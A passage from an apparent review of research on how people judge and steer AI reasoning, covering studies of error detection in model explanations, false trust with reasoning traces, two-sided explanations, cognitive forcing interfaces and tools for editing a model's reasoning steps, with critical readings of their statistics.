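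The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase about confidence. They had little knowledge of their own to draw on. When people in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

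Readers do notice some errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, then asked whether it contained an error. In some versions, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. People reported an error in 69% of the versions with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with omissions. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound versions, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but hardly affected how much they trusted the model.

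These rates may be higher than in everyday use, since people knew from the question there might be something to find. The low figure for omissions is a particular problem for short explanations. In the delivery example, the trace summary omits the possibility of a bank holiday, and nothing in the remaining text looks wrong.

Contradictions can also change what people decide. Three of Kim and colleagues' twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by figures of about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.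 But Si and colleagues also found that when people were right despite a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often was that the explanation contradicted itself.

Readers therefore do some checking. They often catch a conflict between two sentences on the page, but they are much worse at noticing a missing step or a false statement about an unfamiliar subject. To catch those errors, they need information from outside the explanation. When Kim and colleagues gave people links to accurate sources and no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, and agreement with right answers rose from 67% to 73%. Agreement shifted even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

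### An experiment with full reasoning traces

These studies used explanations of a few sentences or a paragraph, whereas the traces of reasoning models can run to pages. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested full traces in their 2026 experiment on false trust. They recruited about 25 people for each of five conditions and asked them to judge a model's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a test set based on India's engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were right. The researchers chose participants without the expertise to solve such problems and paid them $3, plus up to $2 more for correct judgements.

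One group saw only the answer. The other groups each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against the answer.

One problem was to evaluate an integral, and the model correctly chose π²/4 − 2. Its trace uses a symmetry to simplify the integral, expresses doubt about whether this is valid, proves that it is, and revisits the answer several more times. Someone who can't do calculus can't tell whether the proof works, but can see that the model appears to be checking its work. The post-hoc explanation presents a similar solution without the doubts.

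The two-sided explanation has up to 250 words for each side. In the integral example, the case for the answer outlines the solution. The case against it lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, but doesn't identify any in the model's work. The format is meant to let a reader who can't solve the problem judge which case is stronger.

The table gives the results. The researchers reported how many right answers people accepted and what share of the accepted answers were right. The share of wrong answers accepted follows from these figures, because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

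W = R × (share of accepted answers that are wrong) / (share of accepted answers that are right)

For the trace, where the rate of false trust was 42.1%, this is 76.0 × 42.1 / 57.9, or about 55%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 57% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 66% | 42.1% | 60.4% |
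| Trace summary | 64.6% | 52.0% | 58% | 44.6% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 67% | 43.8% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Figures in the paper's other tables differ from these by at most about a point and a half, apparently because those tables include a few more responses.

### Do the results support the conclusion?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures for the trace don't fit this well. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, compared with showing the answer alone. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 21, the same as with the two-sided explanation. If the trace had only persuaded people, the gap would have stayed at about 7.

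The post-hoc explanation fits the conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by five points, the most of any condition. But it also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points, so people's judgements still became somewhat more accurate.

The researchers also write that only the two-sided explanation reduced false trust below the level for the answer alone, although all four kinds of text did so in their results. They attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge of the subject, but they had chosen participants with limited knowledge for every group.

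People were equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided explanation, but they accepted more right answers with the trace and rejected more wrong ones with the two-sided explanation. As with the trusting and sceptical users in the earlier example, the better choice depends on how often the model is right and how serious its errors are. If the model were right 90 times in 100, and people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would make 73 correct judgements with the trace and 66 with the two-sided explanation.

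Participants' ratings give the persuasion argument more support. After judging each answer, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83% of the post-hoc explanations and 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the explanations afterwards and they were not a record of how the answer was reached.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged 56% of answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues see this as a sign that convincing traces make people worse at detecting errors. However, people rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already judged the answer wrong.

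The trace may also inform readers who can't follow the mathematics. Most of the answers whose traces people found unhelpful were wrong. A model may write a more confused trace when a problem is difficult for it, and a reader can notice the confusion without checking the steps. This could explain why people who couldn't check the steps still made better judgements with the trace. Among responses where people said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 59% with the trace, 57% with the two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Post-hoc explanations wouldn't offer the same clue, because the model that writes them is instructed to defend the answer.

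### Which differences are reliable

All of these percentages come from small groups. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, four from each person. For wrong answers accepted, the researchers report 95% confidence intervals of 44% to 63% with the trace and 44% to 64% with the answer alone. The study could easily have missed a ten-point effect, whether harmful or beneficial.

Palod and colleagues also compared each condition with the two-sided explanation, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Only two of the twelve performance comparisons were statistically significant. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the post-hoc explanation (p = 0.017). The trace did not differ reliably from the two-sided explanation in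 accuracy or in how many right or wrong answers people accepted.

Even the two significant results are tentative, because neither would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve comparisons. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The evidence is much stronger for differences in how helpful people found each text, particularly their preference for post-hoc explanations over traces.

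The persuasion argument depends on comparing the trace with the answer alone, but the statistical model doesn't include that comparison. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the trace raised acceptance of right answers by between 2 and 28 percentage points. For wrong answers, the estimated change ranges from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. These ranges don't account for each person judging several answers, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The experiment can't establish whether traces mainly persuade or inform. A separate experiment with 559 people offers a larger test of whether reading them improves judgement.

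### The cost of arguing both sides

Before this experiment, Bansal and colleagues had tested two-sided explanations, which highlight the evidence for both the AI's answer and the main alternative. They also tried showing these only when the AI's confidence was low. Neither approach reliably improved accuracy over showing a confidence score, although people became less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low.

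Si and colleagues found both a benefit and a drawback that were clearer. They had ChatGPT write one argument that each claim was true and another that it was false, then showed people both.

| | When the one-sided explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Accuracy with two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

The two-sided version raised accuracy by 21 points when the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 when it was right, so ordinary explanations give better overall accuracy once the model is right more than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. At that rate, accuracy would be about 76% with ordinary explanations and 69% with two-sided ones. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong, which favors two-sided explanations. Most users of a good model would encounter far fewer errors, at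 least on routine questions.

The loss occurs because a model can also produce a convincing argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly placed him fifth, but its argument for the claim only repeated that he was third, and some readers believed it.

When asked to argue for something false, ChatGPT sometimes conceded the point or contradicted itself, and readers saw that both sides led to the same conclusion. This agreement accounted for 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgements. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. A stronger model may find better objections to a wrong answer, but it may also defend wrong answers better, which would remove a clue that some of these readers relied on.

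## The view that steps help only when people work through them

Most studies of persuasion gave people an explanation and let them decide how closely to read it. Other researchers think this is why the explanations helped so little. They argue that a displayed step is useful if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task and the person actually checks it. A step that doesn't meet both conditions may still make the answer more convincing.

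### When checking is cheaper than redoing

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If software reports only that the maze can be solved, a person has to solve it themselves or trust the software. If the software also draws its route, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

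A valid route through the maze proves that the answer is right. If the route is invalid, the maze may still have an exit, so the person may still have to solve it. The benefit also depends on the question. Fok and Weld predict that someone asked which of three exits is closest would get little help from one drawn route but a lot from seeing the shortest route to each exit.

With text, too, readers can confirm where Einstein was born from one highlighted sentence in a trusted biography, but they can't tell from highlighted praise in a film review whether the critic liked the film, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

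A little arithmetic shows how cheap checking has to be. Suppose a task takes r minutes to do alone, checking the AI's step takes c minutes, and the AI is wrong with probability p. Someone who checks first, and redoes the task only when the check fails, spends c + p × r minutes on average. This saves time if

c < (1 − p) × r

For a 20-minute task and an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, the check has to take less than 14 minutes.

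Easy checking can also make a poor model useful. If people can always tell whether the AI is right, and solve the problem themselves when it isn't, the combined accuracy is a + (1 − a) × h, where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and together they reach 82%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they would reach 94%.

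Fok and Weld also compared 29 decision tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, where people did just as well without the explanation. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

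If this view is right, a step can be useful without being faithful to how the model produced its answer. For example, a person can check a route through a maze just as easily if the software found the exit some other way and drew the route afterwards.

### When people bother to check

Even an easy check takes some effort, and people may not think it worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

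p × L > c

where L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, measured in minutes like c. This assumes that the check catches every error.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

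The highlighted route did not reliably reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. When people saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), they accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

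These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but weaker evidence about written reasoning. Every wrong route had a flaw that anyone could see, whereas errors in a reasoning trace are often much harder to spot.

### Interfaces that require thinking first

If people won't check voluntarily, an interface can make it harder for them to accept an answer without thinking. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

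Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think about an AI's suggestions before accepting them. The 199 participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals, suggested replacements and explained them. The first design hid the suggestion behind a button, the second had people decide before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Experiments with reasoning traces have used similar designs, including a button that reveals the answer and playback that shows one step at a time.

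When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people using these forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. People using the designs found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for the other group. However, people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%), which suggests that people using the designs did slightly worse when the AI was right.

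The benefit was also larger for people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got the whole replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to testing the steps of a language model. They asked 400 people to answer questions on their own and then gave them advice from GPT-4o. One version of the advice gave the model's reasoning but not its answer. For a photo of a jar of chickpeas, for instance, it showed the calculation but left the last sum to the reader.

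With this version, people ignored bad advice about the jars 43% of the time, up from 15% with ordinary advice. But they also used good advice less often, 67% of the time instead of 91%. Any move towards the model's number counted as using the advice. On logic questions from law school admission tests, people rejected wrong advice 63% of the time, up from 44%, and accepted right advice 58% of the time, down from 66%, though that drop could be due to chance.

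Ending the advice with a reminder to verify it was much simpler and worked at least as well on the logic questions. With the reminder, people rejected 56% of wrong advice and accepted 71% of right advice. This was the only version that reliably improved the ratio of good reliance to bad, though not for the jars. Designers therefore can't assume that a more demanding interface will produce better judgements.

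People can also be asked to question a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and the rest just clicked to continue.

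People who named an assumption accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the people who just clicked. The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but in its analysis adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the odds of an accurate review were less than half as high for people who named an assumption as for people who had no prompt. Because the two analyses conflict, the study can't show that either prompt helps.

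### Checking a claim one fact at a time

The forcing designs mostly made people think about an answer or a plan as a whole. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested the view more directly by having people carry out the AI's steps themselves. The 233 participants read ten factual claims, each made up of three smaller ones, and judged whether each whole claim was true.

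One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty designed to bring services into the multilateral trading system, and that every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it. GPT-3.5 split this into three sub-facts: that GATS is a treaty, that it has this purpose, and that all the organisation's members are parties to it. The software retrieved three Wikipedia documents for each sub-fact, and a second language model used them to judge whether it was true. The software then combined the three results into a verdict of "true", which was correct.

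The researchers assigned people to four groups of 54 to 62. Everyone first judged each claim from the documents, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer.

- **One step:** People saw all the documents on one page, judged the whole claim, and then saw only the AI's verdict.
- **Steps shown:** People did the same, but the verdict came with the three sub-facts and the AI's answer to each.
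- **Steps followed:** People judged the three sub-facts in order, using the documents for each, and then saw the AI's answers beside their own.
- **Steps followed, documents rated:** People also had to rate how useful each document was.

The AI's verdict was right for seven claims and wrong for three. Every final answer was "true" or "false", so the accuracy figure for each claim also gives the share of people who accepted the AI's verdict.

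| | One step | Steps shown | Steps followed | Steps followed, documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 66% | 76% | 66% | 68% |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 60% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 73% | 47% | 65% | 46% |

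People in the one-step group were significantly more accurate than those in each of the other groups, and about as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 70% of the time. Showing the AI's steps raised acceptance of wrong advice by ten percentage points but did not increase acceptance of right advice, which fits the view that visible reasoning persuades people more than it informs them.

Working through the steps removed that extra over-reliance. According to He and colleagues, the procedure can beat one-step checking when the AI's advice is misleading, but it did so only for some claims. For a claim about a species of moth, 26% of people who followed the steps rejected the wrong verdict, compared with 9% of the one-step group. For a claim about the company that ran the Orient Express, 15% of those who followed the steps rejected it, compared with 33% of the one-step group. Across all three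 misleading claims, the two groups did equally well. Working through the steps was therefore better than only seeing them, but not better overall than one-step checking, and three claims are too few to show how general the advantage is.

People who followed the steps also rejected more good advice. One true claim concerned Adrian Haynes, a chief of the Wampanoag people who had served in the US Navy. The documents lacked the information to confirm one of the claim's three sub-facts. Only half of the people who followed the steps accepted the AI's correct verdict, compared with 80% of the one-step group. A gap in the evidence is probably easier to overlook when all the documents are on one page.

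Splitting a claim also creates more chances to make a mistake. People who followed the steps, with or without rating documents, judged 73% of the sub-facts correctly. If their errors were independent, they would judge all three sub-facts correctly 0.73³ = 39% of the time, and a single mistake is enough to make a true claim look false. The AI's verdict gave them a chance to fix such mistakes. They switched to a correct verdict less often than the one-step group did, but that difference could be due to chance.

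People who rated the documents judged the sub-facts less accurately than people who only followed the steps, and their overall accuracy was the lowest of the four groups, although the rating was meant to make them read more carefully. They also reported more mental effort than any other group and more frustration than the one-step group. He and colleagues suggest that the extra effort outweighed any benefit from closer reading.

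### Does the experiment count against the view?

The strongest support for working through steps comes from comparing people within the two groups that did so. He and colleagues ranked the people in these groups by how accurately they judged the sub-facts. The better half judged 70% of whole claims correctly, and the worse half 58%. The better half were also more willing to switch to the AI's answer when it was right (59% against 41%), but no better at resisting it when it was wrong.

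He and colleagues say the better half considered the steps more, but they measured accuracy, not effort. Skilled readers would probably do well on both sub-facts and whole claims, whatever procedure they used. Even the better half only matched the average of the one-step group.

However, the one-step group had the same documents and had to reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, much like participants in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of working through evidence. It suggests that following the AI's sequence of sub-facts was no better than reading the documents all at once, but it didn't test what would happen if people saw the verdict first and could skip the evidence.

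The incentives were also weak. Participants earned a flat £4 plus 5 pence for each correct decision, and the maze studies suggest that people check more carefully when they are paid more for accuracy. The sub-facts were largely independent of each other, so people could not use an early step to spot a problem in a later one. Steps may be more useful in a calculation, where each result depends on the one before.

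### Is the checking worth the time?

Even where such work improves judgement, it can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, some people received ordinary advice and others had to finish the calculation themselves. The second group spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question. Fok and Weld note that forcing people to think can slow them down, take more effort and leave them less satisfied. If an assistant drafts a claim in seconds but a user has to read nine documents to check it, checking may take her as long as doing the research herself.

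One reply is that interfaces should ask for this work only when an answer is doubtful or the stakes are high. For example, He and colleagues propose using the step-by-step procedure when the AI has low confidence, and say that demanding procedures may be less suitable for low-stakes work. In the earlier inequality, doubtful answers have a higher p and high-stakes decisions have a higher L, and either can make the same check worthwhile.

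Focusing checks on doubtful answers requires a reliable way to identify them, since a model can be confident and wrong. Even when they are identified, checking them may still not help. Bansal and colleagues gave people two-sided explanations for low-confidence answers and found no reliable gain.

High stakes are often easier to recognise, because a user usually knows whether a date is going into a contract or a note to a friend. Suppose a check takes three minutes and the AI is wrong 2% of the time. If a mistake takes half an hour to fix, a perfect check saves only 0.6 minutes on average and isn't worth doing. If a mistake takes an eight-hour working day to fix, the check saves 9.6 minutes. But people who followed the steps in He and colleagues' experiment rejected only about a third of the wrong advice. At that rate the saving falls to about 3.3 minutes, barely more than the check takes,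 without counting the harm from rejecting right answers.

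## Whether editing steps gives real control or only a feeling of it

People who edit a step may feel in control even if the model ignores the change. A better test of control is whether the finished output gets closer to what they wanted. Many studies of editable steps rely on ratings instead, and those that also measured results found weaker evidence of improvement in the results than in the ratings.

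### Three tools for the same analysis

Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared a chat interface with the two tools they had built after their formative study. In all three, GPT-4 Turbo wrote Python code to answer a question about a dataset, and the software ran the code.

The Stepwise tool divides the analysis into subgoals, such as cleaning a column or drawing a chart. For each subgoal, it lists the model's assumptions, paired with the actions that follow from them. The user can edit, reorder, add or delete these before the model writes the code for that subgoal. After the code runs, the tool shows the next subgoal.

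The Phasewise tool divides the whole task into three phases. The model first lists the columns of data it selects as relevant, along with its assumptions about each column and about the final output. It then writes a plan in plain language based on these, and finally writes code based on the plan. Users can edit the assumptions, the plan and the code.

The chat tool also listed the model's assumptions, but users could not edit them or the code. To change anything, they had to send another message or edit an earlier one.

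Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each tool, making 36 attempts per tool. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the model would fail without help, and ran every task ten times on every tool to confirm this. In one task, which asked for the top five highly rated products by Nivea, the model missed Nivea's sub-brands and did not extract the ratings properly from a messy column. Participants had 15 minutes per task. When they said they had finished, a researcher checked the result and pointed out any remaining problem so that they could fix it.

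| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What people felt* | | | |
| In control of the analysis | – | Higher than chat (p = 0.001) | Higher than chat (p = 0.004) |
| Easy to step in and correct the model | – | Higher than chat (p = 0.011) | Higher than chat (p = 0.012) |
| Easy to verify the result | – | Higher than chat (p = 0.016) | Higher than chat (p = 0.016) |
| *What happened* | | | |
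| Tasks not completed | 1 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Times people said they had finished when a problem remained | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | – | 8% longer than chat | 21% longer than chat |

The differences in the lower half of the table could all be due to chance. The ratings probably reflect more than politeness towards the researchers, because participants did not favour the new tools on everything. They found the tools no easier to steer overall, felt no more successful with them, and found the amount of information more overwhelming in Phasewise than in chat.

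The completion figures are weak evidence about control, because many attempts would have ended in a wrong answer without the researcher's hints. How often people stopped too early is more informative, since outside a laboratory nobody would have pointed out the problem. People did so in 36% of attempts with chat and 22% with Stepwise. That 14-point improvement would be worthwhile if real, but by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a 7-point worsening to a 35-point improvement.

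The higher ratings may also owe less to editable assumptions than they seem to. Stepwise and Phasewise let people edit the code and ask questions about it in a side panel, and the chat tool allowed neither. Many participants were frustrated that they couldn't edit the code in chat. One copied a line of code into a message, corrected it and asked the model to put it back. A chat tool with an editable code window might have closed much of the gap in ratings.

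Some edits had no effect or an unwanted one. The model sometimes appeared to ignore a changed assumption. Editing an early step made the tool regenerate all later steps, which erased any edits to those steps, so some people avoided going back. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of perceived control and say that future work should measure actual control.

### Editing a reasoning trace as a tree

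Data analysts can at least read the code to see whether an edit worked. Reasoning traces are harder to edit because they are long and it isn't obvious where to start. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with a tool called Hippo.

DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace in response to the user's question. GPT-4o then sorts the trace into topics and subtopics, and Hippo displays them as a tree that grows one box at a time. In the paper's example, a user asks where to travel during spring break, and the trace contains the line "Wait, what is the user's budget?" GPT-4o flags this as a point where the user could help, so Hippo pauses until the user answers or skips the question. An early prototype paused at every box, which demanded too much attention, so the researchers limited the pauses to flagged boxes and filtered out questions that closely resembled earlier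 ones.

Users can also edit, add, delete or regenerate any box. When they are done, Hippo puts the revised text in place of the original trace and has DeepSeek-R1 write a new answer from it. When users point at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights related boxes in the tree. GPT-4o selects the boxes by similarity of meaning, so a highlight does not show that the box influenced the sentence.

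Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an editable plain-text trace for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent help. The other was whether to confront a friend who visits often and eats your food without asking.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Hippo | Editable plain text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 5.75 | 4.19 | 0.003 |
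| Awareness of assumptions | 6.25 | 4.69 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 6.06 | 5.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 6.06 | 5.50 | 0.147 |
| Would use it for high-stakes decisions | 5.25 | 4.00 | 0.089 |

People could edit the trace in both conditions, so being able to edit was not enough to make them feel in control. One said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four people typed their own experiences or opinions into it. The rest deleted text or changed nothing.

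Even with Hippo, people rarely edited the tree unless Hippo paused to ask them something. One participant said the reasoning made sense and they did not feel like changing it. The pauses may account for much of the difference in how much control people felt they had. The study did not test this with a chatbot that asked the same questions without showing any reasoning.

The answers to those questions seem to have affected the output. One participant wrote that the friend in the dilemma tended to gaslight a little, and the model's new response suggested what to say if the friend did so. The participant had real control over the content here, but could have typed the same detail into an ordinary chat.

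Also, the control ratings measured how easily people could control the intermediate steps, not the final answer. A tree with buttons for deleting and adding boxes is bound to score well on that. Ratings of the answer itself rose by about half a point, which could be due to chance.

The dilemmas had no correct answer, so the study could not measure verification or determine whether people's increased confidence in their decisions was justified. Pang and colleagues do not claim that users' feedback made the outputs more accurate or more personal. They also warn that people might steer the model towards a harmful result and become more confident in it.

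*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain in ratings. Twelve people planned trips and study or fitness schedules. The tool turns what the user has said into an editable graph, which might link group size to accommodation and accommodation to budget. Average ratings for trust and control were 5.71 out of seven with the graph and 3.25 with chat on the same model. People also found the graph more mentally demanding. Here too, nobody assessed whether the plans were better.

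Some participants rarely edited the graph but kept checking it to see whether the model had drifted from their priorities. Seeing what the model has been told may be enough to make people feel in control. It could also help them steer the model if they notice a missing constraint and mention it in the chat, but the study didn't count how often this led to a better plan.

### The 24-point gain in accuracy

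*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) does report a large improvement in results, with a tool that draws a model's written reasoning as a graph. Users can flag a doubtful step, remove a step and everything that depends on it, or add their own. The model then continues from the corrected reasoning.

The researchers used Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, on three sets of problems. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The third set contains 100 planning problems that the researchers wrote themselves, such as scheduling a conference. In the comparison condition, people saw the reasoning but could only accept the answer or have the model start again.

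| | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without editing | 74.8% | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy with Vis-CoT | 91.7% | 94.1% | 92.0% |
| Reduction in wrong answers | 67% | 71% | 75% |

The headline gain of 24 percentage points comes from the planning problems. The researchers recruited 24 people from a local university, most likely students, with backgrounds in computing or related fields. These participants were divided at random between Vis-CoT and the comparison conditions, so fewer than 24 people made the corrections behind the Vis-CoT results.

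Many of the users could probably have worked out the answers themselves, though Pather and colleagues do not say that anyone gave them the answers. In the paper's main example, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells six cows and buys eight chickens, and the question is how many legs are on the farm. The model correctly counts 98 and then adds two for the farmer. The user removes that step and gets the right answer in under 15 seconds. Anyone who can do this sum can correct the model's answer without the graph. For StrategyQA, the researchers write that users added steps from their own knowledge.

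The Vis-CoT study has no group that solved the problems alone, so it can't separate the tool's effect from what people already knew. If people could always tell when the model was wrong, they could match the Vis-CoT results by solving on paper 67% of the maths problems, 71% of the StrategyQA questions and 75% of the planning problems that the model got wrong. People with computing backgrounds could plausibly solve that share of the school maths problems.

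Putting one's own knowledge into the output is still a kind of control, and the comparison group had no way to do it, not even by sending a message that the farmer's legs don't count. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve a weak model's answers if the software lets them correct it, but not that editing the reasoning works better than typing a correction or replacing the answer.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Pather and colleagues report no significance tests and do not say how many problems each person worked on. At the average of 285 seconds per problem, all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set would take about 104 hours, so the participants presumably worked on a sample.

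In a later experiment, people had much less success correcting a stronger model. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gave 80 people recruited online four GSM8K problems each, with solutions from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the solutions were wrong. Participants could comment on a step they thought was wrong, and the model then rewrote the steps after it. One group saw ordinary reasoning, and the other saw longer reasoning divided into labelled, self-contained steps.

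| | Ordinary reasoning | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected, among those people | 60% | 36% |

People rated the labelled steps reliably higher for usefulness and ease of use, but did not perform better with them. The differences in measured performance favoured ordinary reasoning but were not reliable. Many people in both groups never recognised a wrong solution, so being able to correct a step did not help them.

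The difference from Vis-CoT is probably due largely to the kinds of errors in each study. Llama 2 got about a quarter of the GSM8K problems wrong, and Pather and colleagues say most of its errors were arithmetic slips or misread conditions. Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of the problems, so Schröppel had to draw the wrong solutions from the few it still failed. The newest models make even fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder for users to spot.

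### Aiming at a known target

Finding an error and correcting it are different skills, and researchers can test correction alone by giving people a target to match. Zhang and colleagues did this for Malleable Prompting and found that texts matched the target slightly but reliably better, while people's sense of control rose much more.

A study of programmers points to the same conclusion. *NaturalEdit* (2025) tested software that summarises code in plain language. The user either edits the summary or gives an instruction and reviews how the summary changes. The model then rewrites the code to match. Twenty programmers each made three changes to one project with NaturalEdit and three to another with a simpler version. On a stock-price dashboard, for example, they had to reformat the dates on a chart and add a line for the current price. Annotated pictures showed the intended result.

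Programmers got about 57 of 60 changes right (95.0%) with NaturalEdit and about 49 of 60 (81.7%) with the simpler version. They took about 20 minutes with either. The median rating of control was six out of seven with NaturalEdit and five with the simpler version. The paper reports no significance test for correctness, but the difference is one of the better signs that an editable step can improve the result as well as the experience.

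The researchers' logs suggest how NaturalEdit might give users more control. With the simpler version, people bypassed the summary and typed instructions for 95 of 111 changes. With NaturalEdit, they made 72 of 104 changes through the summary, which gave them a chance to catch misunderstandings before the model changed the code. In some cases, the edited summary revealed that the model planned to hard-code particular month names instead of writing a general rule for formatting dates. However, NaturalEdit also linked each part of the summary to the matching code, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from editing.

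Direct manipulation, which generally means acting on objects on the screen, can be much faster than typing requests when people know exactly what they want. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) had people reproduce a fixed program. When they typed requests to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, only nine of 18 finished within half an hour, and six gave up early. The median time was 5 minutes 17 seconds with direct manipulation and 7 minutes 11 seconds with both methods. But these people were changing the program itself, so the result supports editable outputs more than editable intermediate steps.

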